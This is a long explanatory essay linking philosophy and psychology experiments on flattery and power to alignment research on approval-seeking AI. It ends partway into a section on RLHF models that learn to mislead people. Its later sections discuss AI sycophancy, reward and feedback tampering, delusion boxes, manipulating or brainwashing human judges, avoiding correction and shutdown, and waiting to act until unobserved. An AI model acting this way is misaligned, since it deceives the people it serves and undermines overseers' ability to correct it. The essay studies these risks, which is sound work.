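If Kojève is right, a strong enough wish for approval should lead a powerful person to give up control over the people who judge him. Strauss disagreed. He denied that the best kind of person seeks recognition, and he pointed out that neither classical nor biblical morality encourages statesmen to extend their rule over everyone to get it. He also thought that people might remain dissatisfied in Kojève's final state even if they had every reason to be satisfied, because people aren't always reasonable. And since wise people don't want to rule, an unwise tyrant would probably end up running that state.

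Strauss's argument seems stronger, at least as a prediction about rulers. A ruler who needs recognition from people he respects could make do with a small circle of generals and poets and leave everyone else as they were. Kojève replies that there is no reason to limit how many people can recognise you, but a ruler who would enjoy more admirers doesn't necessarily need them. It is also easier for a ruler to decide that his flatterers have unusually good judgment than to free a country, and he would then be getting praise from people he respects.

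Kojève's choice of ruler, Stalin, doesn't help his case. In *Kojève's letter to Stalin*, Weslati explains that Kojève thought authority exists only where people freely and consciously recognise it, and that a tyrant who has it doesn't need force. In March 1941 Kojève nevertheless took a long letter for Stalin to the Soviet vice consul in Paris, and Weslati thinks he expected an invitation to Moscow in return. By then frightened colleagues had been praising Stalin for years, and there was little sign that dissatisfaction with their praise was leading him to free anyone.

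The exchange also leaves out propaganda. Kojève thought that a philosopher who keeps his ideas to himself can't be sure that he isn't mad, and that the agreement of a few friends isn't enough because they may all share a prejudice. The philosopher has to convince more and more people, and whether he was right then depends on how history turns out. But Kojève called his own kind of philosophy political propaganda. If agreement is the test, a ruler could pass it by taking over the schools and persuading every child in the country. His recognition would be sincere and come from citizens who were legally his equals, but he would still have manufactured it.

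### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Adam Smith discussed unearned praise in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In a passage quoted at the start of *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021), he says that people want others to approve of them and also want to be what others ought to approve of. Smith argued that society needs the second desire, because people who had only the first would only try to appear good.

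Smith thought that someone who praises us for a thing we didn't do is really praising another person, and that we should get no satisfaction from it. For example, a woman who wears make-up should take little pride in compliments on her complexion. But he admitted that some people do enjoy such praise. A liar who entertains a dinner party with adventures he never had is pleased when the guests admire him. Smith explained that the liar sees himself as he believes his companions see him, and forgets for a while how they would see him if they knew the truth.

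Hiero's complaint about flattery doesn't apply to the liar, whose guests sincerely admire him. The liar may also respect his guests, so he isn't in the master's position either. The only fault in their praise is that it isn't true of him. Smith thinks this ought to spoil the praise, but that a vain man often enjoys it anyway.

Theriault and colleagues study the feeling that one *should* behave in a certain way, which they identify with the second of Smith's desires. Unlike Smith, they separate moral obligation, which comes from a person's own values, from social obligation, which comes from other people's expectations. People often do what others expect even when no praise is on offer and they have no moral conviction about it, for example when they try not to cough in a quiet hallway. Theriault and colleagues propose that we learn to feel anxious about violating expectations because it makes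 other people's reactions harder to predict, and the brain uses energy to cope with that. They present a mathematical model of the theory but don't test it on anyone in the paper. If the theory is right, power might weaken the sense of social obligation too, because a dictator who starts shouting in meetings can still predict that his ministers will nod.

Relying on the wish to deserve praise has a weakness, because the person who has that wish must also judge whether he deserves the praise. A ruler with an honest view of his poetry would get nothing from forced compliments, but one who thinks he is a fine poet will feel that he has earned them. The schoolteacher who wants to be a good teacher, not just to be told she is one, can satisfy that wish by teaching better or by lowering her standards.

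### Praise that people know to be empty

If the philosophers are right, people should get little from a compliment they know is insincere. The easiest way to test this is to give people such a compliment and see how they react.

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that gave them feedback on their contributions. Some participants received praise that they believed was based on their performance. Others received similar praise after learning that it had nothing to do with how well they were doing, and a comparison group got neutral messages. Those who received the meaningless praise felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who got neutral messages. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

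Hiero could at least hope that some of his courtiers meant their praise, while these participants knew that the praise was uninformative, and it came from a machine that had no opinion of them. Their response suggests that kind words can have some effect by themselves. But the study had only 41 people in three groups, or about 14 in each, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. So sincere praise could have been much more pleasant than flattery without Fogg and Nass being able to tell.

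Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to dvm360's *Start sucking up* (2010), participants read a flier advertising a clothing store that complimented them on their fashion sense, though the store had never met them. When participants had time to think, they discounted the compliment and adjusted their opinion of the store accordingly, but their quick reactions remained more favourable. According to the American Marketing Association's summary of the paper, the two attitudes coexisted, and the favourable one had more influence on what followed.

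Chan and Sengupta say flattery works because people have a basic desire to believe good things about themselves, according to a research summary from their university (HKUST, 2010). Consistent with this, flattery had less effect on participants who had first been given another way to affirm their own worth. If rulers are similar, an insecure ruler may be more susceptible than a complacent one to praise he knows is false. However, Chan and Sengupta measured opinions of a store. A person can feel slightly warmer towards a store that has complimented him without gaining what Hiero lacked, the feeling that somebody approves of him.

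Most flattery is less transparent than a flier. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk examined why people so often believe it by comparing people who received compliments with people who only observed them. The recipients judged the flatterer more favourably than the observers did. Vonk concluded that vanity explained this better than the possibility that recipients were too busy with the conversation to be suspicious. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them and the person giving it doesn't seem like a flatterer.

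This matters for Hiero's argument, which assumes that a tyrant will be suspicious. An observer at court might see at once that a minister is lying when he praises the ruler's poem. The ruler, who likes the poem, may just think the minister has good taste. So a ruler can agree that flattery is worthless and still enjoy a great deal of it, because he doesn't recognize it as flattery.

In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) used a brain scanner to compare responses to the two kinds of praise. They showed students at Tohoku University a grid of scattered Ls and asked them to decide as fast as possible whether it also contained a T. After each attempt, one of three cartoon faces of different colours gave feedback. The sincere face said "Excellent! Nice" after a fast answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The flatterer said "Excellent! Nice" whatever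 the speed. The third face displayed a row of Xs. The students did 90 practice rounds to learn how each face responded, then 144 more in the scanner.

The results from 31 students favour Smith. The students said the sincere face made them happier than the flatterer did, although it told them they were slow about half the time. The right nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to rewards, was also more active after sincere praise than after flattery. Chance alone would produce a difference that large with a probability of about 2 percent, after correction for the five regions tested. But the students liked the flatterer better than the row of Xs and said it made them happier. So knowing that praise was unconditional seems to have made it less pleasant, but not to have removed the pleasure entirely.

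The brain result is weaker than it sounds. Neither kind of praise produced significantly more activity than the row of Xs in any of the five reward regions, and a search of the whole brain found no significant difference between sincere praise and flattery. The students also knew exactly what the flatterer would say once its face appeared, whereas the sincere face might say either of two things. The nucleus accumbens is known to respond more to rewards that are better than expected, so it may have been reacting to good news rather than to sincerity. Because the faces had no feelings, the experiment also can't show how much people care about the feelings behind praise.

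Before the scan, Fujiwara and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire about how much they seek praise. Those who scored higher showed less preference for the sincere face over the flatterer. The correlation was −0.42, so praise-seeking accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that preference. The happiness ratings showed no such relationship. If the finding holds up, the people most eager for praise may be the least particular about whether it is true. They may also be more likely than most to seek positions where they will get a lot of it, but nobody in the study had any power.

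### What power adds

A ruler could be more suspicious of praise than the students in these scanner experiments, because he has good reason to think his ministers are afraid of him, while the students had no reason to think that of a cartoon face.

David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972) reports an experiment on how power changes managers' views of the people they manage. Students acted as managers in a simulated business. They believed they were supervising workers in another room, but Kipnis had scripted the workers' output so that every manager saw the same performance. Some managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, and they used these powers freely. Others had to rely on persuasion. The managers with more power were more likely to think that their own control made the workers try, and less likely to think that the workers wanted to do well. They also rated the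 workers' performance lower and were less interested in meeting them socially.

The managers explained why people worked for them much as Hiero explained why people rose to their feet for him, but the explanation doesn't seem to have made the managers miserable. A manager who thinks "they worked hard because of me" takes their obedience as a compliment. He may well be less moved by a worker's kind words and more impressed by his own leadership.

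The managers' low opinion of the workers looks more like the problem of Hegel's master. The workers' output was identical, so power had apparently lowered the managers' view of them. If people also care less about the approval of those they look down on, power would reduce the value of subordinates' praise even when it was sincere. Kipnis didn't measure how much his managers enjoyed praise, so this effect on praise is a guess.

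In *How Power Corrupts Relationships* (2012), Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky report five studies of how power affects the way people see favours. In the first three, they gave people powerful roles or used word exercises to make them think about power, and asked about favours they remembered or imagined receiving. People who felt powerful were more likely to think the other person had done the favour for selfish reasons, and were less grateful, less trusting and less keen to return it. The fourth study used income as a rough measure of power within marriages. Spouses who earned more than their partners were more cynical about their partners' favours and reported being less committed to the marriage. The fifth indicated that powerful people became suspicious in response to generous acts, rather than being cynical about everyone.

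That last result matches what Xenophon has Hiero describe. The tyrant is suspicious of a man who brings him a present, but not of one who ignores him. The marriage study is weaker evidence, since spouses who earn more may differ in other ways, and someone already unhappy in a marriage may readily think badly of a partner's favours.

Related studies give both papers some support, though none repeats them exactly. *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (1998), by Jennifer Georgesen and Monica Harris, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people with more power tended to rate themselves higher and others lower, as Kipnis's managers had rated their workers. *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (2015), by Oliver Schilke, Martin Reimann and Karen Cook, found that when two people depended on each other to different degrees, the more powerful one trusted less. The agreement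 with Inesi and colleagues matters because some of their evidence came from word exercises of a kind that has often failed to replicate elsewhere in social psychology.

Schilke and colleagues' explanation is that people with little power need their partner to be trustworthy, so they hope that he is, and hoping makes them believe it. A powerful person needs his partner less, so he is freer to be suspicious. If that is right, a ruler should be most suspicious of people he could easily do without and least suspicious of anyone he depends on. A dictator who relies on his head of security may find that man's loyalty more convincing than a gardener's, although the head of security is in a much better position to betray him.

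This seems to conflict with the findings on Park and colleagues' chief executives, who apparently weren't suspicious enough. The most likely explanation is that their potential flatterers mostly worked at other companies. The executives could do these people favours but couldn't fire them, so they had less reason to attribute the compliments to fear. Suspecting a flatterer's motives may also weaken a compliment's effect less than one would expect. An executive can think "he wants a seat on my board" and also "but he's right about my strategy". Chan and Sengupta's participants recognised the store's motive, and the compliment still had some effect.

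Suspicion would have a larger effect if Byrnes is right that approval is more rewarding when an encounter feels important. Someone about to meet a critic who could ruin her will probably be thrilled by a kind word from him. Nobody has tested this on rulers, but after twenty years in power, a ruler may feel that no meeting with his subjects is important, because their disapproval can't harm him. Their praise might then bore him even if he believed every word, and he would have to look for someone whose opinion was still in doubt.

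### What the drive responds to

Hiero, Hegel and Smith disagree about why controlled praise disappoints, and the experiments suggest that it doesn't always. Much of the disagreement is about what the approval drive responds to. It might respond to approving words and gestures, regardless of who produces them or why. It might respond to what we believe other people feel about us. Or it might respond to merit, in which case praise pleases us only as a sign that we have done something well.

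Consider a ruler who writes poetry. Each reading makes a different prediction about when he will be pleased:

| Situation | If the drive responds to words | If it responds to believed feelings | If it responds to merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courtier praises a poem, and the ruler knows that he is lying and that the poem is bad | Pleased | Not pleased | Not pleased |
| The courtier lies, and the ruler believes him but knows that the poem is bad | Pleased | Pleased | Not pleased |
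| Schools have taught everyone to love the poem, and the ruler knows that it is bad | Pleased | Pleased | Not pleased |
| The ruler knows that the poem is good, but nobody has read it | Not pleased | Not pleased | Pleased |

If the drive for approval responds to words, flattery is enough, and a ruler can get as much as he likes by frightening people. If it responds to what he believes people feel, he has to believe the flattery, so either the flatterers must be convincing or he must avoid asking questions. Making people really admire him would be more reliable, because there would be no pretence to discover. If the drive responds to merit, controlling the judges doesn't help. A ruler who wants to be a good poet, for example, would have to write better poems, or at least persuade himself that he had.

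The best evidence that words of praise can still please is Fogg and Nass's computer experiment, in which participants knew the praise was meaningless and enjoyed it anyway. Chan and Sengupta's flier experiment also supports this, as does Fujiwara's, in which students were happier with the flatterer than with a row of Xs. All three effects came from mild compliments in short experiments, so they show that empty praise is better than none but not that it could satisfy somebody for long.

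Several findings suggest that the pleasure of praise depends on believing that it is sincere. In the brain-imaging study of reputation and social media use, the nucleus accumbens responded when participants merely believed that other people had described them in flattering words. Inesi and colleagues' powerful participants were less grateful for similar favours when they doubted the motive, which would be odd if the favour alone mattered. In an everyday example, Smith's liar knows that he hasn't earned the guests' admiration, but he believes it is real and is delighted. Many people would also rather learn that a friend had praised them behind their backs than hear the same words directly, presumably because the friend had less reason to pretend.

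The main experimental evidence that merit matters is that Fujiwara's students preferred the face whose praise depended on their speed, even though it criticised them. But that face was also more informative and less predictable, and either difference could explain the preference. Everyday experience may be better evidence. Most people would be uncomfortable if a teacher admired them for an essay they had copied, and some would confess. Others do good work they never show to anybody, although Byrnes would say they are often imagining an admirer.

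No experiment described here properly separates believed feelings from merit. An experiment might do so by telling people that a judge thought very highly of them because of a marking error that the judge would never discover. They should enjoy the judge's good opinion if the drive responds to believed feelings, but not if it responds to merit.

On the present evidence, people seem to respond to the words of praise, to the feelings they believe are behind them, and to the wish to deserve them, in proportions that vary from person to person. The words alone probably have a small effect, and the believed feelings probably matter more. People do want to deserve praise, but their judgment of their own merit is easily corrupted. The three are easily mixed, as in Vonk's vain recipients, who hear kind words, conclude that the speaker means them, and feel that they deserve them.

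Hiero's complaint is therefore true of a ruler who knows that the praise he receives is forced and cares what people feel. Such a ruler would be dissatisfied, as Kojève said, but he could respond without freeing anybody. He could stop asking whether the applause was sincere, or he could stop threatening people and take over their schools and newspapers instead, so that in time they really did admire him. A ruler who cared only about the sound of applause would have no reason to go to that trouble. The wish for sincere approval may therefore give a powerful person a stronger motive to control what other people think than the wish for applause alone.

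## How an approval-seeking AI could act on the people who judge it

Rulers who want sincere admiration have to change what people think, and their tools for doing so, such as schools and newspapers, have been slow and unreliable. Some AI researchers worry about a hypothetical machine that would seek the same admiration with better tools. Byrnes calls it brain-like AGI, meaning a general AI that learns as the human brain does, steered by a reward function its programmers write.

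In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a research group has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and is running a powerful AI based on it. The AI plans with its own model of the world, and the reward function teaches it what to plan for. So far it is a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and covers its tracks whenever that earns reward. The programmers know this and ask Byrnes what to put in the reward function instead. They are in a hurry because he assumes other groups will build their own versions within a year or two, possibly within months.

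One option is to start from human social drives. Byrnes would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out the reversed versions that people feel towards enemies. The programmers would first have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions in its learned model. Then they would have to draw its attention to people, using software that detects faces and speech, and reward it when someone it admires seems pleased with it. Much of the training could be ordinary conversation, in which a person asks for help, the AI solves the problem and the person says "great!" The programmers could also choose whom the AI admires, a person Byrnes calls Hugh, by giving it a classifier that recognises Hugh on video.

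### Approval now and approval later

Suppose Hugh asks the AI to design a flood barrier, and the AI wants his immediate approval. A sound design might please him, but so might a shoddy one with a confident summary and a handsome drawing, and he can't tell by looking at the design whether the barrier will hold. The AI therefore has a reason to be sycophantic, that is, to tell people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Byrnes's own example is a request for a plan to keep future AIs safe. Experts disagree about such plans, so wrong ones must have convinced at least some of them.

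Making the AI care what Hugh will think in twenty years, after the barrier has been through a few storms, would give it a reason to build a good barrier, but also twenty years to manipulate him. Byrnes thinks that an AI ruthlessly pursuing people's eventual approval would be worse than a sycophantic one, because it would try to take over the world and brainwash everybody.

He also considers an AI that takes pride in being helpful, and expects it to be more sycophantic if it learns what counts as helpful from most people. Few of us describe people as helpful when they keep pressing a point and won't "agree to disagree". The optimist in his dialogue replies that a sycophantic AI could still do useful work on tasks that people can check. This seems right for tasks such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The pessimist doubts that any checkable task would be enough to protect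 the world from the next group's AI. Protective measures can be hard to check in advance, as with a flood barrier before there has been a flood.

Training might not produce honesty even if Hugh values it. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how honest it seems. Suppose Hugh has approved of a thousand of the AI's answers, 900 of which were honest. Honesty is a fairly good guide to what earned the reward, but Hugh's expression of approval is a better one because it was present all thousand times.

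In the pessimist's extreme case, an AI that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into becoming adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could feel far more adulation than any human has ever felt. Giving the AI sympathy as well might not stop it, since a devoted fan can be very happy. Byrnes thinks a strong Sympathy Reward on its own could lead an AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

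These predictions depend on the AI wanting only approval. Most people want their friends' lasting approval but would never drug a friend to get it, partly because they want other things too. Byrnes hopes that some mixture of motives could similarly restrain an AI. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, but no airtight proof that it can't.

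### Editing the score and editing the scorer

An AI could also get its reward without involving Hugh. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two problems of wireheading. In the easy problem, the AI tampers with the system that produces its reward. If it plans to get the highest number out of a piece of code, rewriting the code to return a higher number may be more effective than doing the work.

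The easy problem can be solved by having the AI score its plans with its current scoring code. If that code gives points for diamonds, a plan to rewrite the code gets none, because the plan produces no diamonds. Byrnes argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that human brains work more or less like this, and that plenty of people would turn down the chance to wirehead. A father who loves his children would probably refuse a pill that made him blissfully indifferent to them, because he judges the offer by what he cares about today.

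*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an AI that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the AI visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares change the reward for rocks or diamonds when the AI steps on them. An AI that simply maximises its reward uses these squares to make both valuable, then collects everything.

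An AI that scores its plans with its current reward function may or may not avoid the user, depending on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it stays away from the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores this, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. So an AI may avoid the person who would correct it even if it has no wish to edit its own score.

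In the hard problem, the score itself depends on a human. Suppose the AI's code gives it points for Hugh's satisfaction. The AI could then get top marks without changing the code, by brainwashing Hugh into being delighted. Scoring plans with the current code doesn't prevent this, because that code gives the brainwashing plan a high score. Demski hopes that approval-directed agents, which choose actions their overseer would approve of now, might avoid this.

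Punishing the AI for manipulation doesn't solve the problem either, because the programmers would have to think of every kind in advance, while the AI keeps getting smarter. Demski gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures to build bridges, and then plays a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. Its trainers can label examples of this trick as failures. But the AI may conclude that "building a bridge" means whatever its trainers labelled as building a bridge, and no example can correct that misunderstanding. It fits every label at least as well as the intended meaning does, and to rule it out, the trainers would have to label the same example both right and wrong.

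Everitt and colleagues' categories fit the path from conduct to reward described earlier. An AI that rewrites its reward function triggers the reward directly, much like Olds's rats. Everitt and colleagues group this with "feedback tampering", in which the AI interferes with the people who train the function. For example, the AI on the grid walks around its user, which prevents him from expressing his disapproval. In another of their examples, an AI that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. Their other main category is tampering with the information the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

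### The delusion box

The faulty GPS receiver is a simple case of what Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a delusion box: any device that lets an agent rewrite information from the world before it reaches the agent's senses. They asked which kinds of agent with unlimited computing power would use one.

An agent that wants reward doesn't even have to be sure that the box exists. Let q be the probability that it does, let 1 be the highest possible reward per step, and let r be the average reward for honest work if there is a box. Trying to use the box brings an average of at least q. Ignoring it brings at most

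q × r + (1 − q) × 1,

which generously assumes that the agent could earn the full reward by honest work if there were no box. The first amount exceeds the second once q is greater than 1 / (2 − r). With honest work at 0.7, the agent will use the box by the time it is 77 percent sure that there is one.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a fixed goal would also use the box if the goal depended only on what it observed. An agent that wanted to predict what it would see next would use it too, because it could make everything it saw predictable. An agent that wanted knowledge wouldn't rely on the box, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs.

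A reward-seeking AI that uses a delusion box to fake approval would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It has to fake only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately, and it may need to do so to avoid being shut down. Ring and Orseau considered what happens when the outside world can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

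As a remedy, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its raw observations. The car would then get no reward for fooling its GPS receiver, because it would know that it hadn't arrived. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this can work if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

For an approval-seeking AI, though, the remedy may move the danger elsewhere. If the AI knows that recorded applause is fake and gets no reward from it, it has to seek real applause, which it can get by changing people. A ruler who cares whether his admirers are sincere is in much the same position.

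### Changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility mathematically. Most methods of training AI treat people's preferences as fixed. In the paper's model, a person's preferences can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions can change them.

In one of their examples, an AI can either show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes such material at first, so the AI loses 100 points by showing it to him. But seeing it also turns him into a believer who enjoys it, so the AI gains 100 points at each further step. Its total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. If the AI is scored at each step by the man's preferences at that step, and it plans more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

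We could try to protect him by scoring everything the AI does by his original preferences. That works if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will keep him one and will convert him back if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he wishes at every step that it would stop.

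Scoring the AI by the man's final preferences is even worse. The AI then gets the best score by converting the sceptic, even if it plans only one step ahead, because he judges the conversion after it has changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings partly resembles this, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

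The paper compares eight ways of deciding which version of a person the AI should satisfy, and finds flaws in all of them. Some reward the AI for influence the person wouldn't want. Others are so cautious that they often rule out any action by the AI. For example, one rule allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In the conspiracy example, the only behaviour it allows is doing nothing.

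Influence can also be good for people. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and comes to love swimming. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the "correct" answer may depend on facts the equations leave out. The model also doesn't show how easily an AI could change anybody's mind, because it assumes that one step turns the sceptic into a believer.

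An AI might change social norms too slowly for anyone to notice. Byrnes's pessimist worries about an AI that sincerely wants to respect the norms but also wants something they forbid. Without ever planning to, it might shift the norms a little at a time until they allow what it wants. The optimist answers that a capable AI would notice the pattern and, if it cared about the norms, would object to it. He thinks human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could look ahead.

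### Judges who don't exist

An AI that wants approval needs some way of recognising people, and it may mistake other things for people. The innate detectors that Byrnes attributes to human brains make mistakes in both directions, since some people feel sorry for teddy bears and some feel nothing for strangers. Byrnes worries that an AI with similar detectors might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of humans.

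An AI that seeks approval would also have a motive to find and exploit such mistakes. A classifier that recognises Hugh on video may accept an old recording of him, or an artificial Hugh who says "great!" every second of the day. An AI that fed the classifier such footage would be using another kind of delusion box.

An AI that knew the artificial Hugh felt nothing might get no reward from him, because in Byrnes's account the reward depends on thinking about another person's feelings as well as on seeing a face. But Fujiwara's students got some pleasure even from a cartoon flatterer, so knowing that a judge is fake may weaken the reward without removing it. The effect would depend largely on whether the programmers had built a drive that responds to words of praise, to feelings the AI believes the judge has, or to merit.

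An AI might also be able to simulate people in enough detail that they really had feelings, if that is possible at all. Their admiration would then be sincere, so even a better detector of fake judges wouldn't reject them. The AI would have chosen its judges, as a party leader does by filling a hall with supporters, but it could also design them to admire it. It might then stop trying to win over the rest of us, but it would still need electricity and computers, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from taking them away.

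### When reshaping people pays

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates when an AI would get more approval by reshaping its judge, Hugh, than by flattering him. Suppose honest work gets an average of 0.7 units of approval per round, because Hugh doesn't always like the truth, and flattery gets 0.8. Reshaping Hugh takes 10 rounds, during which the AI gets no approval, but afterwards he gives it 1.0 units every round.

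| Strategy | Total over T rounds | Over 20 rounds | Over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 × T | 14 | 70 |
| Flattery | 0.8 × T | 16 | 80 |
| Reshaping the judge | T − 10 | 10 | 90 |

Reshaping beats flattery when T − 10 is greater than 0.8 × T, or when there are more than 50 rounds. An AI that looks 20 rounds ahead flatters Hugh, and one that looks 100 rounds ahead reshapes him. This is Byrnes's contrast between sycophancy and brainwashing, and the same drive produces both. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a class of simple cases. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the best long-run average reward it can get after changing him is higher than the best it can get without changing him.

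The AI may also value rewards less the longer it has to wait for them. Suppose it plans indefinitely but values each round's reward at a fixed fraction of the previous round's. Reshaping then beats flattery only if that fraction, raised to the tenth power, is above 0.8, which requires a fraction above about 97.8 percent. An AI that discounts rewards by even 3 percent per round would therefore stick to flattery.

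Making an AI short-sighted doesn't prevent all manipulation, because some manipulation is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention at first but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not. The researchers note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The short-sighted AI in the toy calculation isn't honest either.

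So far the AI has been certain to succeed. Suppose instead that reshaping works with probability p, and that if it fails the AI earns nothing, perhaps because Hugh finds out and switches it off. Reshaping then earns p × (T − 10) on average. This can't beat flattery unless p is above 0.8, however long the AI plans for. At p = 0.9, reshaping earns more than flattery only if the AI plans for more than 90 rounds.

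A more powerful AI is more likely to succeed and may need fewer than 10 rounds. It may also lose less if it fails. If nobody could punish it, and it could go back to flattering Hugh after a failed attempt, reshaping would be worthwhile once T exceeded 40/p + 10. That means more than 90 rounds for an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success, and more than 410 for one with a 10 percent chance. People's ability to switch the AI off therefore makes a risky attempt a bad choice.

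The size of the reward also matters. The calculation assumes that a reshaped Hugh gives 1.0 per round, but the pessimist imagined an AI that enlarges people's capacity for adoration. If that raised the reward to 5 per round, trying to reshape Hugh would be worthwhile for the AI with only a little more than a 16 percent chance of success, even if failure earned it nothing.

An AI might also be averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose our AI values a total reward at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. At p = 0.9, it would need more than 810 rounds, instead of 90, to prefer reshaping. But if success were certain, it would still need only 50, because there would be no risk to avoid.

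Byrnes makes a similar point in the comments on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. A reader had suggested that risk-averse AIs would cooperate with people for modest payments, and Byrnes replied that once an AI can act in the world without anyone checking, it can take what it wants without risk, so our offers are worth nothing to it. The reader thought the payments would still matter to such an AI, however rich it became, but agreed that the plan could fail if attacking were much easier than defending. On the toy numbers, risk aversion helps most while people can still stop the AI, so it may be more useful for keeping an AI from seizing power than for restraining one that already has it.

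### Where the comparison with rulers fails

An AI might have a longer horizon than a ruler. If a round lasts a year, reshaping takes a decade and doesn't beat flattery for fifty years, but few rulers last that long. If a round lasts a day, as it might for an AI that talks to people constantly, fifty rounds take less than two months. An AI also doesn't age and can be copied. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of institutions that remain stable for extremely long periods while pursuing almost any set of values. But a company may replace its AI with a new version after a few months, and an AI that expected this and didn't care about its successor would have a shorter horizon than most rulers.

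Rulers also have rivals, and need generals and policemen who might turn on them. A failed attempt to seize more power can get a ruler killed, and Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. An AI might also have rivals. Byrnes expects several groups to build one, though he thinks a single system may end up dominant. Competing AIs could expose one another's flattery to Hugh, or they could compete to flatter him better.

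A ruler may also tire of praise, as Hiero tired of his banquets. An AI's reward function would determine whether it ever had enough approval. The programmers could write in a limit, but they would have to think of it, and the limit would have to hold when the AI tried to get round it.

The largest difference between a human ruler and an AI may be how much each can change other people's minds. Nazi radio and China's new textbooks had only modest effects, so a ruler who tries to reshape his judges is unlikely to get close to a perfect score of 1.0 from them. An AI might be much more persuasive by tailoring its approach to each person, but turning people into the pessimist's adoring fans would require brain-altering technology that nobody has. Byrnes assumes that a superintelligent AI could invent it, and someone who doubts this should worry less about the extreme case.

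An AI would also start out with much less power than a ruler has. Its programmers could inspect it, retrain it or switch it off, so at first it would probably do best by being honest or flattering them. They couldn't learn much from its good behaviour at that stage about what it would do later. As Byrnes's optimist says, an AI that only fears getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

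Finally, rulers often believe their flatterers. An AI that modelled people accurately might avoid this mistake, which has helped to bring rulers down, because it would know which of its admirers were pretending. If its drive for approval responded to what it believed people felt, it would also get little from forced applause like Nero's, and would have no use for soldiers in the audience to enforce it. It would have a reason to do good work where that was the easiest way to win sincere admiration, and otherwise to change the audience.

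## What AI systems trained on human approval have done

The AI in Byrnes's scenario is hypothetical. Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, lack humans' innate social drive. But developers train them partly on people's ratings, so human approval still affects how they behave.

A developer first trains a language model to predict huge amounts of text. People then rate or compare its answers, and a second program, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict which answers they will like. Finally, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also use training material generated from written principles, but that human feedback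 is still central.

A thumbs-up affects a chatbot only if the developer uses it in later training, which makes the kind of response people liked more common. A model can therefore come to flatter people without wanting their approval, just as flowers evolved to attract bees without wanting to. This means experiments on language models reveal little about how an AI that wanted approval would plan, but they can show whether rewarding approval produces good work or work that only looks good.

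### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models and had people check their work. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct but rewarded the models on a measure closer to human approval.

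For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This measure agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

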